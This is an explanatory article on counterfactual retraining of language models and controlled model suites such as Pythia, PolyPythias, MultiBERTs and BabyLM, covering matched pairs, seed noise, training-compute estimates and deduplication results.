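# Controlled model suites and the cost of counterfactual retraining

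## Counterfactual retraining and controlled model suites

Counterfactual retraining is a way to find out why a language model behaves as it does. Researchers repeat all or part of the model's training with one factor changed, then compare the new model with the original. The factor is often something in the training text, but it can also be the model's size, architecture or random seed. A controlled model suite is a set of models trained alike except for stated differences. The group that builds a suite usually publishes it so that others can make comparisons without paying for all the training themselves.

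The association between gender and occupation is a convenient example because several groups have studied it. Many language models are more likely to continue a sentence about a nurse with "she" than with "he". The obvious explanation is that "nurse" appears with "she" more often in the training text, but the association might also come from first names, from descriptions of nursing that contain no pronouns, or from later training in which a company shaped the model's answers.

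Comparing finished models cannot settle whether training data caused a behavior. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) recorded which pronouns 22 language models produced for 40 occupations. The models mostly followed the gender split of the real workforce, which the paper attributes to biases in the training data. That explanation may well be right, but the comparison could not test it because no two models differed only in the pronoun counts of their training data. Microsoft's Phi-3, for example, used pronouns slightly more evenly than others did, but it also has its own training data, size, architecture (the arrangement of calculations inside the model), tokenizer (the program that cuts text into units) and tuning, any of which could be the reason.

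Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025), in *open-sci-ref-0.02*, complain that published models differ in nearly every respect at once. For example, EuroLLM-1.7B scores below a model of the same size that they trained on FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web corpus, although EuroLLM was trained with 13 times as much computation. The data or the training recipe could explain the gap. Comparing models within one company's family removes only some of these differences. *TokSuite* (2025), a study of tokenizers, notes that models in one family may differ in how long they trained, and that the smaller Qwen-3 models learned partly from the outputs of stronger ones.

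### What goes into a training run

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Tokens are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026) gives the example of "unbelievable", which might be split into "un", "believe" and "able". Parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. Models in published suites range from about 14 million to about 12 billion parameters.

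At each training step, the model predicts the tokens in a batch of text, and a program called the optimizer shifts every parameter a little in the direction that would have reduced the error. The optimizer also keeps running averages of its recent corrections, called the optimizer state. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at some step. To resume a run exactly, a researcher needs both the checkpoint and the optimizer state, because an optimizer that starts with empty averages will make different corrections from the same parameters.

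Hyperparameters are the settings people choose before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate, which sets the size of each correction. The data order is the order in which the model sees the text. The seed is a number that fixes the random choices of a run, mainly the initial parameters and the data order. In *PolyPythias*, which added new seeds to an existing suite, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) point out that a new seed also changes which documents sit side by side, because their software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences.

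Post-training follows pretraining and turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Researchers who want to study pretraining often stop before this stage. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), for instance, compares architectures using models without post-training, because post-training adds noise and might itself cause a difference between the models.

### What a matched pair needs

A matched pair is two models that share everything except the factor under study. For the nurse question, one model could be trained on the original text and the other on the same text, in the same order, with the masculine pronouns made feminine. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Pythia*. They argue that if they had compared two different datasets, many factors that might explain the results would have varied at once, with no way to control for them.

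They also set out three requirements that a suite must meet for such work. Public access means that anyone can obtain both the models and the training text; without the text, nobody can count or change the pronouns in it. Training provenance means that the suite includes intermediate checkpoints, every model saw the data in the same order, researchers can link each checkpoint to the exact text the model had seen by then, and the builders have documented the procedure and hyperparameters. Consistency across scale means that the builders made the same design decisions at every size, over several orders of magnitude, while staying reasonably close to how people train the best large models. Otherwise, a difference between a small model and a large one might have nothing to do with size.

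Biderman and colleagues surveyed six earlier suites and found none that met all three requirements. The model with the fewest checkpoints had two in OPT, eight in BLOOM and thirty in GPT-Neo, while every Pythia model has 154. One well-known earlier study of memorization used GPT-Neo even though its different sizes were trained on slightly different datasets in different orders.

Rerunning only part of a training run also requires a checkpoint, its optimizer state and the ordered batches of text that followed it, according to *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI because those come with all three. Even when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same state on the same text, the results differed, which they attribute to the way the work spreads across many chips. They therefore ran each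 condition of the experiment, such as "original text" or "edited text", several times and compared the averages.

Some training variables cannot be held fixed at the same time. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compares small models trained on two bodies of text, BabyLM and Britannica. The BabyLM corpus contains more tokens, so an equal number of passes through each corpus gives the BabyLM models more training steps. The researchers therefore also capped the steps at the Britannica figure. One BabyLM model then made 2.91 passes through its text, compared with four for the Britannica model. The cap equalized the steps but made the number of passes unequal, and the number of distinct tokens still differed. The BabyLM models kept their advantage in judging which sentences are grammatical, so extra steps cannot account for it. A control of this sort can do little more than rule out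 one explanation while leaving others open.

Editing the training data can also change more than the experimenter intended. For example, deleting every document that mentions a nurse would remove a lot of medical text along with the pronouns. Swapping the pronouns in place changes much less, though Nadkarni and colleagues warn that edits of a few tokens may be too small to have an effect.

They interpret a positive result using the standard definition from causal inference, in which a property of the data has a causal effect if changing it under controlled conditions measurably changes the model's behaviour. The property need not be the only cause. If a model retrained with different pronoun counts still prefers "she" for nurses, but by a smaller margin, then the counts affected the preference and something else probably did too.

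### Why one pair is rarely enough

Differences caused by a training run's random seed can be larger than the effect under study. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) trained Google's BERT, an early language model that fills in missing words, 25 times with different seeds. They wanted to separate facts about one trained model, which they call an artifact, from facts about the procedure that produced it.

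Their main case study was a version of the nurse question. They measured how closely each model's gender associations for 60 occupations tracked US employment figures. The correlation ranged from 0.1 to 0.7 across models that differed only in seed. They then trained each model for another 50,000 steps on text with gendered pronouns swapped at random, and the range became 0.0 to 0.4. Because those ranges overlap, a researcher who compared one untreated model with one treated model from another seed could easily have concluded that the swap had no effect or increased the correlation. Comparing each model with its own treated copy showed a clear effect, with the average correlation falling from 0.42 to 0.26 (p = 0.001). The treated copies also had more training, but 50,000 steps is a small addition to two million.

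They also trained 25 new models from scratch on the swapped text to test whether swapping the text throughout training worked better than swapping it only at the end. The averages were 0.19 and 0.26. Without shared starting points to pair the models by, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), so the 25 full training runs did not settle the question.

In 2021, Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) released a similar set for GPT-2, OpenAI's earlier next-word predictor. The set has five models with 124 million parameters and five with 355 million, each with its own seed and about 610 checkpoints. The researchers felt that existing projects concentrated on producing useful models and neglected the process of making them. They also published their failed runs. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*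 (2025) built on this approach by training three architectures with six seeds each, so that for a given seed all three trained on the same text at the same step.

### Counting the cost

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a training run takes. The usual estimate, from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, is

C = 6ND

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. The 6 has a simple origin. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, which gives 2. Working out the corrections afterwards costs about twice as much, which gives another 4.

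A model with 100 million parameters trained on 10 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 10⁸ × 10¹⁰ = 6 × 10¹⁸ operations. The 1.7-billion-parameter models that Nezhurina and colleagues trained on 300 billion tokens each needed about 3 × 10²¹ operations, about 500 times as many.

An experiment multiplies this figure. Suppose a team wants two arms, five seeds and four sizes (100, 200, 400 and 800 million parameters), all trained on 10 billion tokens. That makes 40 runs and 9 × 10²⁰ operations, 150 times the compute of the single small run. The largest size uses over half of it. If the team gives larger models proportionally more text, each doubling in size quadruples the compute, and the largest size uses three quarters of the total. So researchers have to choose between more arms, more seeds and larger models. Van der Wal and colleagues trained nine extra seeds at each of five sizes and stopped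 at 410 million parameters because they could not afford more. *TokEval* (2026) used more arms instead, with 46 tokenizer configurations, all at 1.27 billion parameters, and two different mixes of training data.

The formula is least accurate for the small models that make up most suites, because it leaves out the part of the computation that grows with the length of text the model processes at once. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, puts the omission at usually under 10% for the models it covers. By the fuller formula that Kaplan and colleagues give, including this part would add about a third to the figure for Pythia's 70-million-parameter model and about 3% for its 12-billion-parameter one. Researchers also disagree about what N includes. Kaplan and colleagues leave out the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers. Only 19 million of the small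 Pythia model's 70 million parameters lie outside the embeddings, so compute figures for the same run could differ more than threefold depending on whether N includes them.

Compute estimates for post-training by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores, need extra terms. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds the compute for generating the answers and checking them against a reference model, which brings the total to roughly 10 operations per parameter per generated token.

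Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the operations needed to train the final version of a system, which excludes trial runs. Finding good hyperparameters takes many earlier runs, and in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) this search used about as much compute as the experiment it was for.

### Five designs

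Researchers have defended five ways of getting a trustworthy comparison out of a limited budget:

- Train a matched family of small models, varying size, seed or data, as in Pythia and its successors.
- Train on about as much text as a child encounters, as in BabyLM, so that a whole run is cheap enough to repeat many times.
- Rerun only part of a longer training run, from a saved checkpoint, with the text altered.
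- Insert many different test passages at random into a single run and compare those that went in with those that stayed out. *Hubble* (2025), a suite for studying memorization, uses inserted text in this way.
- Retrain matched pairs at billions of parameters and accept having few of them. The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) cost about $35,000 each.

The defenders disagree first about whether a fixed budget is better spent on many small training runs or a few large ones. The answer depends partly on how well results from small models match those from larger ones. Nezhurina and colleagues found that their rankings of conventional web datasets stayed broadly stable as model size increased from 0.13 to 1.7 billion parameters, but one unconventional mixture, MixtureVitae, rose from near the bottom of the rankings to the middle.

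Tuning complicates any such disagreement because a shared learning rate may suit one arm better than another. The comparison then partly measures how well the settings suit each arm. *Physics of Language Models* reports that differences between architectures can nearly disappear at 1.3 billion parameters once researchers tune each model carefully.

Some effects may also depend on model size, however good the tuning. Biderman and colleagues found that models with at least 2.8 billion parameters came to do better on questions whose terms were common in the training text, but this link was largely absent in smaller models.

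## The case for matched families of small models

Studying how a property of language models changes with size requires models that differ in little else. Commercial developers have little reason to build such a family, since they want each model to be as good as possible. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built Pythia to provide one. Biderman and colleagues prioritized consistency, "controlling for as many potential sources of variation as possible", and accepted that this might make some of the models weaker.

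Each layer of a Pythia model has two main parts: attention, which draws on earlier words, and a feedforward network, which processes each position separately. Builders of very large models had begun to run the two parts side by side to save time, but the usual advice was not to do this below about 6 billion parameters. Pythia runs them side by side at every size. If the design had changed at 6 billion parameters, researchers could not have separated the effect of that change from the effect of size. The small Pythia models did not show the expected penalty, scoring about as well as models of the same size in Meta's OPT suite, which were trained on the same number of tokens.

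A shared suite also saves money, because EleutherAI paid for the training once and other groups can use the same checkpoints to study unrelated questions. The original Pythia paper examined three such questions: whether swapping pronouns late in training reduces gender bias, whether a text's position in training affects memorization, and whether models do better on terms that appear often in the training data. Van der Wal and colleagues intended the extra seeds in PolyPythias for researchers who cannot afford to train even a 410-million-parameter model from scratch.

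### What Pythia holds constant

The main suite has eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. All eight train on the same text in the same order, drawn from the Pile, a public collection that EleutherAI assembled from 22 English sources, including academic papers, web pages, books and computer code. Training lasts 143,000 steps of about 2.1 million tokens each, or just under 300 billion tokens in total.

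Pythia uses the same batch size for every model, four to eight times the usual size for models under a billion parameters. This was somewhat risky, because researchers generally believed that small models need small batches to learn reliably, but Biderman and colleagues found that the small models trained without trouble. As a result, every model in the suite has received the same number of updates on the same text by step 50,000.

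EleutherAI saved 154 checkpoints of each model: one before training, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. It also published a tool that prints the contents of any batch. For the nurse question, a researcher could count how often "nurse" appeared near "she" up to step 50,000 and compare that count with the behavior of the checkpoint saved at that step. Biderman and colleagues urge people to count this way instead of using totals for the whole corpus. The standard models stopped training before they had read all 334 billion tokens of the Pile, so those totals include text the models never saw.

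Some things do change with size. The peak learning rate falls from 0.001 in the 70-million-parameter model to 0.00012 in the largest. Depth also doesn't increase steadily. The 1-billion-parameter model has 16 layers, fewer than the 24 in the 410-million-parameter model, but its layers are wider. A property that depends on depth could therefore dip at 1 billion parameters and recover at 1.4 billion, where the model again has 24 layers. The 1-billion-parameter model is also the only one trained in the bf16 number format, according to a copy of EleutherAI's project page kept by Ecosyste.ms. The others used fp16, but the 1-billion-parameter model's training broke down late in the run in that format.

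The models in Pythia's first release were trained less consistently. Three sizes used batches twice as large as the others, and the learning rate fell to zero for the two largest models but only to a tenth of its peak for the rest. Biderman and colleagues retrained the whole suite to remove these differences, then repeated their analyses and reached the same conclusions. The model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M* also reports no difference in benchmark performance between the two releases. The old models are still available, so comparing the releases at those three sizes provides a rough, unplanned test of the effect of batch size.

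### The deduplicated copy

EleutherAI trained every size a second time on a deduplicated version of the Pile. A program estimated how much text each pair of documents had in common and removed near-copies. This cut the corpus from 334 billion tokens to 207 billion. Earlier work had suggested that models trained on deduplicated text perform better and memorize less of it.

Biderman and colleagues found no clear benefit to performance from deduplication. The table gives the scores behind this finding, in percent, with the standard model first and the deduplicated one second in each cell. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. WinoGrande tests whether it can resolve an ambiguous reference between two candidates, so guessing gives about 50%.

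| Parameters | LAMBADA at step 93,000 | LAMBADA at the end | WinoGrande at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 21.4 / 23.0 | 18.5 / 19.2 | 52.8 / 49.2 |
| 160M | 36.8 / 39.8 | 32.8 / 34.2 | 53.1 / 49.7 |
| 410M | 50.0 / 52.9 | 51.6 / 52.4 | 53.7 / 53.4 |
| 1B | 54.9 / 57.3 | 56.2 / 58.0 | 53.7 / 52.9 |
| 1.4B | 59.2 / 59.8 | 61.6 / 61.9 | 57.3 / 56.6 |
| 2.8B | 63.3 / 63.3 | 64.7 / 65.1 | 59.4 / 58.2 |
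| 6.9B | 65.7 / 67.0 | 67.3 / 68.9 | 60.9 / 63.1 |
| 12B | 68.4 / 69.7 | 70.5 / 71.0 | 63.9 / 66.0 |

On WinoGrande the standard models lead at the six smallest sizes and the deduplicated models at the two largest. On LAMBADA the deduplicated models lead at all eight sizes, but always by less than two standard errors. These eight wins are weaker evidence than eight independent trials would be, because all the standard models trained on one sequence of text and all the deduplicated models on another. The order of the text could by chance have favored the same side at every size. Only training both sets of models with new seeds could rule that out, and no such runs exist for the deduplicated set.

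Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two arms differ in at least three ways. Deduplication removed the near-copies from one arm. The deduplicated corpus also runs out after 207 billion tokens, so the models read about 93 billion tokens of it a second time. Finally, the mixture of sources changed, because the Pile's builders had repeated some sources to give them more weight, and removing copies undoes part of that weighting.

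The checkpoints help show the effect of the deduplicated models' second pass through their data, which began at about step 99,000. At step 93,000, these models led on LAMBADA by an average of 1.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 at the end of training. The lead may have shrunk because rereading helps less than fresh text, but most of the shrinkage was in the smaller models, whose scores were also changing for other reasons. Both 70-million-parameter models, for example, got worse at LAMBADA in the last third of training. Biderman and colleagues looked at a wider set of benchmarks and saw no evidence that the second pass did harm.

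The effect of removing copies can't be separated from the effect of changing the mixture using any of the checkpoints. That would require training another set of models on data with copies removed and the original proportions restored, which would mean discarding text from the less repeated sources. Biderman and colleagues suspect the mixture is responsible. They suggest that the Pile's deliberate repetitions may be more useful than accidental ones, or that deduplication helped in other studies mainly because the duplicated text there was poor.

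The result is good evidence that deduplicating the Pile does not produce a large gain on these benchmarks at this number of training tokens. It also shows that deduplication can remove 38% of the Pile's tokens without visibly lowering scores. Duplicates may still have effects, because opposing effects could have cancelled out and these benchmarks do not measure memorization.

### PolyPythias and the size of seed noise

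The original Pythia suite has one run per size and corpus. PolyPythias adds nine runs with different seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. EleutherAI had added the 14- and 31-million-parameter models to Pythia after the original paper, at alignment researchers' request. The 45 new runs use the same code, hyperparameters and corpus as the standard Pythia models and add about 7,000 checkpoints.

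The suite also includes six runs at 160 million parameters that separate the seed's effect on the initial weights from its effect on the order of the training text. The model card for EleutherAI's *pythia-160m-seed1* lists three models with new text orders and the original initial weights, and three with new initial weights and the original order. Three of each is a small sample, but a researcher who finds that a behavior varies between seeds can use them to investigate whether the initial weights or the text order is responsible. EleutherAI also publishes the shuffled index for each seed, so researchers can rebuild the exact order of the text.

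Van der Wal and colleagues found that average accuracy hardly depended on the seed at most sizes. Individual answers depended on it a good deal. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two models would reach by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Between seeds it peaked near 0.7 around step 1,000, settled at about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is about 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two models choose the same option about 62% of the time. (The early peak is probably an artifact, they suggest, of untrained models all making the same wrong choice.)

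A team might edit the training text, retrain with a new seed and find that the model has changed its answers to over a third of the questions. The edit may have had no effect, because a new seed alone would change about that many answers. A shift in average accuracy would be more informative, since average accuracy varies much less between seeds.

Models of every size began to use grammatical gender correctly between steps 100 and 1,000, and at about the same time shifted sharply towards male words. Their measured gender bias then varied widely between seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues doubt that the models really differ so much and blame the benchmarks, some of which are short or contain poor questions. If they are right, more seeds would help with the nurse question only up to a point, and better test sentences would help more.

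The suite has a flaw at its two smallest sizes. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped*, EleutherAI trained the original 14-million-parameter model only on the deduplicated Pile. The nine new seeds used the standard Pile. The original 31-million-parameter model is now also labeled "deduped" in van der Wal and colleagues' online collection of their models. At these sizes, then, the suite seems to offer nine matched models and one that also differs in its data. The kappa figures compare each new seed with the original model, so at these sizes they would mix the effect of the seed with the effect of the corpus. Leaving out the original model avoids the problem.

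### Two runs that went wrong

Van der Wal and colleagues looked for outliers by comparing each run's final accuracy with that of other runs of the same size, on four tasks where all the models did better than chance. Only two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 at 410 million parameters, were outliers. Both also had loss spikes, or sudden jumps in prediction error, during training.

Two of the fifty runs failed, both among the ten at the largest size, 410 million parameters. Ten runs are too few to say whether instability grows with size, though the 1-billion-parameter model's breakdown in fp16 also suggests it might. A researcher who had trained just one pair of 410-million-parameter models could easily have drawn one of the bad seeds and attributed its low scores to the data.

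They then tried to describe how the failures developed. They reduced each checkpoint to 14 statistics of the model's weights, such as their average size and spread, and fitted a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that sorted the checkpoints into five states. Healthy runs passed through the states in order, while the two bad runs skipped a state and later fell back to earlier ones. The bad runs left the normal path long before their scores dropped, but this was of limited use as an early warning because reliable predictions of final performance needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, by which time most of the money has been spent.

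### Whether the smaller models predicted the larger ones

The case for families of small models depends heavily on the idea that we can learn about larger models by studying small ones. Van der Wal and colleagues make this claim in two forms, and both are narrower than they first appear.

Researchers trained small classifiers, or probes, to recover information such as parts of speech, names and sentiment from the internal activity of models of different sizes. They tracked the probes' results over the course of the models' training and correlated the curves across sizes. The average correlations were 0.99 for the probes' accuracy, 0.98 for how efficiently the models stored the information, and 0.94 for how fast the representations were changing. They conclude that the stability of smaller models is "strongly indicative" of the stability of larger ones.

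Correlations like these show that the curves rise and fall together, but not whether they reach the same level. The levels differed, with models above 100 million parameters storing information about meaning 5 to 10 percentage points more efficiently than the smaller ones. Some of the common shape may also come from the common training schedule. Van der Wal and colleagues observe that the rate of change roughly follows the learning rate, which rises and falls at the same steps in every model.

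The other form of the claim concerns the hidden Markov models. When fitted to the 31-, 70- or 160-million-parameter runs and applied to the 410-million-parameter ones, they explained 96 to 97% of the variation in final accuracy (R²). The version fitted to the 14-million-parameter runs explained only 18%. This is prediction only in a narrow sense, because the method needs checkpoints from a larger model that someone has already trained. The regressions also used only ten runs, two of which had failed badly, and separating those two from the other eight is enough to produce a very high R². At 160 million parameters, where no run failed, the states of the hidden Markov model fitted to that size explained 3% of the variation. The small models do seem to help identify failed larger runs, but there is much less evidence that they can rank healthy ones.

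Some trends in the same experiments did not carry over to larger models. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, benchmark accuracy fell at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. Earlier work attributes this decline, called saturation, to internal representations that are too narrow for the size of the vocabulary. Extrapolating from the four smaller sizes would have wrongly predicted a decline at the fifth.

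*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) found another such break using the same runs. It compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different seeds on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. It used seeds 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which avoided the mismatched originals. Later in training, the larger models grew more alike again across seeds, but the smaller ones never did. At every size, models agreed sooner on common words and function words than on rare words and content words. On this evidence, seed noise measured in a 14-million-parameter model is a poor guide to seed noise at 410 million. The paper suggests that a model may need a certain size before it can learn stable probabilities.

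### An ageing instrument

Pythia dates from 2023, and critics mainly object that its models are old, were trained too little, and have only one seed at each size above 410 million parameters.

Pythia's age matters most by the standard Biderman and colleagues set themselves, that a suite should stay reasonably close to how people train the best large models. Pythia came close to the practice of 2022, but practice has changed since. The models work only in English, and EleutherAI released them without post-training, so researchers cannot use the released versions to study assistants or agents. Biderman and colleagues wrote that top performance was not a core requirement, and the 14-million-parameter model's card says that Pythia "is not a product". That is a fair defense for research on how training works in general, but a weaker one for research on whether a result holds for models built today.

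The Pythia models are undertrained by current standards, but not by the Chinchilla scaling law, a 2022 estimate of the most efficient use of compute, which recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. Every model was trained on 300 billion tokens, which is about 4,300 per parameter for the smallest of the original eight and 25 for the largest. Van der Wal and colleagues found that scores kept improving well past the recommended point. Developers now routinely train models of a few billion parameters on trillions of tokens because the extra training makes a small, cheap model better. The larger Pythia models did not get that extra training.

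Because every model in the family is trained on the same number of tokens, larger models get less text per parameter, so an apparent effect of size might be an effect of how thoroughly each model was trained. Comparing an early checkpoint of a small model with the final checkpoint of a large one can match the text per parameter, but the two checkpoints then differ in learning rate. The rate declines over the whole run, so the early checkpoint's latest updates were large, whereas the final one has had time to settle.

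Biderman and colleagues considered training several copies of each Pythia model with different random seeds, but decided that doing so rigorously would be "ruinously expensive". They estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million and thought training one copy of each size was a better use of their resources. PolyPythias provides additional seeds for models up to 410 million parameters, but the larger models still have only one. Van der Wal and colleagues report that another group trained ten seeds of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 210 billion tokens. This is the sort of evidence Pythia lacks, but the group had not released the checkpoints as of early 2025.

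At the larger sizes, the standard and deduplicated copies are an imperfect substitute for two seeds. A pattern that appears in both probably does not depend on one lucky run, but a difference between them could come from the seed or the data. EleutherAI also publishes the records of prediction error for its runs, so a failure as dramatic as those of seeds 3 and 4 should be visible, though subtler differences between seeds would not be.

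After long use, researchers know some of these suites' faults and work around them. Because of a known problem with fp16, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* ran all its Pythia models in a more precise number format than the one they were trained in. It also dropped one of Stanford's five larger GPT-2 models because of a separate known problem. A newer suite might have just as many faults that nobody has found yet.

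### Work on the suites in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have continued to choose Pythia over newer models, mostly for the reasons its builders gave. *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) used three Pythia sizes because their architecture is consistent and their checkpoints let researchers follow training without repeating it. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studied how attention comes to help a model choose between the meanings of an ambiguous word. It developed its methods on the 14-million-parameter model and then studied the 410-million-parameter one, which did nearly as well on the task as the 12-billion-parameter model. Larger models would have required more compute and added little for this question. The paper then used the extra seeds to check its findings.

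Other studies need models trained from different seeds for their main comparison. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) gives the same sentences to two models that differ only in their seed and measures whether their internal axes line up better than randomly rotated ones would. It repeats this at five model sizes and 29 points in training. With two unrelated models, a mismatch could come from the data or the design. By contrast, *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses only the final checkpoints of two Pythia models alongside GPT-2 XL, so it makes little use of the suite's controls.

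*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) comes closest to the nurse question. It follows social bias in ten 410-million-parameter Pythia models that differ in seed, and in 25 models from DataDecide, a suite built to compare data recipes (choices of sources, filters and mixture). Comparing the two groups is a sensible way to test whether bias depends more on chance or on data, but the groups are not matched. The DataDecide models have 1 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens, a third as much text as the Pythia models. The ten Pythia runs also include seeds 3 and 4, which could exaggerate the role of chance. Repeating the analysis without those two would take little work.

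EleutherAI credits Pythia with inspiring several later open projects, including OLMo and the LLM360 project's Amber and K2 models. Outsiders can also rerun Pythia's training when the published checkpoints are not enough. In *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints*, teys7007 retrained the 160-million-parameter model from scratch for *Copying Before Suppression*, a 2026 conference paper. The paper studies a period early in training when the model does worse than chance at identifying which of two named people receives something in a sentence. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart were too coarse to show this period, so the new run saved one every 50 steps, and performance was lowest at step 2,850. The low point in the released model may fall at a slightly different step because the new run used a different seed.

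## The case for training on child-sized amounts of text

Every Pythia model trains on about 300 billion tokens, far more than a person reads or hears in a lifetime. Some researchers, many of them linguists and cognitive scientists, train models on 100 million words or fewer, which is about what an American child has heard by the age of 12. They think these models are worth studying in their own right, because a model trained on a child's supply of words can be evidence about what a child could learn. A standard model of this size also takes only about 10¹⁸ operations to train, under 1% of the compute for Pythia's 160-million-parameter model, so a team can edit the text and retrain from scratch for each new hypothesis.

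### Why more text can spoil an experiment

Linguists have argued for about fifty years over the poverty of the stimulus, the claim that children hear too little to learn grammar from the evidence alone. For example, a child who had heard only simple questions might conclude that English forms them by moving the first "is" to the front. That rule would turn "The nurse who is tired is leaving" into "Is the nurse who tired is leaving?" Children reliably reach the right rule anyway, which gives "Is the nurse who is tired leaving?" Nativists conclude that children are born with constraints that exclude the wrong rule.

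Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Bigger is not always better* that language models can test this claim. If a model with no built-in knowledge of grammar learns the right rule, learning that rule does not, in principle, require such knowledge. The test works only if the model had no relevant advantage over a child. A model trained on trillions of words may have seen many of the revealing sentences that children rarely hear. Its training text may well include linguistics textbooks that print the disputed examples.

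Psycholinguists also use language models to study reading. Surprisal theory holds that the effort of processing a word grows with its surprisal, −log p(word | context), so improbable words should slow readers down. Language models supply the probabilities. For years, models that predicted text better also predicted reading times better, but Wilcox and colleagues cite work in which recent large models do worse than smaller ones, possibly because they predict rare words more easily than people do. Oh and Linzen (2026) call current models' predictions superhuman and attribute this to the models retaining far more from training than any reader knows and recalling the preceding text almost perfectly. Training on less text would reduce what a model retains, but probably not how well it recalls the last few sentences.

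For counterfactual retraining, the paper's most useful argument is that researchers cannot reliably edit a corpus they cannot inspect. The Pile's makers estimated that it was about 97% English but could not reliably determine which other languages it contained. If a corpus has only 100 million words, a team can search all of it for a construction, check the search by hand and delete what it finds.

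Training from scratch also permits experiments that nobody could run on people. Researchers cannot randomly assign children to grow up bilingual, for example. *Bringing Up a Bilingual BabyLM* compares GPT-2 models trained on matched 100-million-word corpora in one language or two, made with synthetic text and machine translation. The bilingual models did about as well as the monolingual ones in one language and also did well in the second.

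### The BabyLM challenge

Much of this work uses the corpus or rules of the BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023. Entrants may train on at most 100 million words in the Strict track and 10 million in the Strict-Small track. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller et al., 2025) starts from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million over 12 years. The organizers rounded this up to 100 million. The 10-million-word limit corresponds to the first two to five years of life.

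The amount of text resembles a child's experience more closely than the content does. In 2023, about 56% of the BabyLM organizers' corpus was transcribed or scripted speech. Film subtitles made up nearly a third of the corpus, and conversations with children only 5%. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) describes a revised corpus in which conversations with children made up 29%. Entrants in that round could also use their own text. The organizers changed the corpus again for 2026, after an analysis found more toxic and hateful sentences in it than in the text used to train larger models such as BERT, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

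The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The nurses work" and "The nurses works". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so it does not need to answer questions or follow instructions. Tasks from two older collections, GLUE and SuperGLUE, test comprehension, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and each requires some further training. EWoK tests everyday knowledge. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the 2026 tests, which also measure human likeness by comparing surprisal with reading times, and by comparing the order in which models and children learn words. In the first two rounds, the organizers removed test items with words that hardly occurred in the training corpus, so a model was not penalized for a small vocabulary.

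*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) notes that the challenge has both engineering and scientific objectives. The two conflicted over repetition. At first, entrants could train on the text as many times as they liked, and the 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, made over 450 passes in Strict and over 2,000 in Strict-Small. Repeating the text that often is good engineering if text is scarce, but children don't hear every sentence thousands of times.

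Since 2025 the organizers have limited how many words a model on the leaderboard may train on, counting repeats. The limit is 1 billion words in Strict and 100 million in Strict-Small, which usually means ten passes through the training text. Choshen and colleagues explain that heavy repetition is implausible for a child and favors teams with more computing power. They chose not to limit compute itself, partly because entrants can count words more easily than operations. Entrants must also submit checkpoints, starting with one for every million words up to 10 million, so that others can compare the models' progress with children's.

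### What the rounds found

ELC-BERT scored 0.74 overall in 2023, against 0.71 for Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens. On BLiMP they nearly tied, at 0.85 and 0.84. The gap was larger on a test of whether models prefer a grammatical rule or a superficial one, such as whether the word "the" is present, when their examples fit both. ELC-BERT scored 0.47 and Llama 2 scored 0.26. This test counts for 20% of the overall score, so the difference accounts for more than ELC-BERT's entire lead. A child-sized corpus was enough for strong grammar scores, but the result is weaker evidence that a small model had overtaken a large one in general.

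ELC-BERT's many passes over its training data also made it hard to tell how much its architecture had helped it win. Wilcox and colleagues therefore retrained it for only 20 passes, along with LTG-BERT, the simpler design it was based on. Both models' scores fell slightly, to about the level of the other leading entries. With equal training, the winning architecture was no better than its rivals, and ELC-BERT's addition to LTG-BERT made no clear difference.

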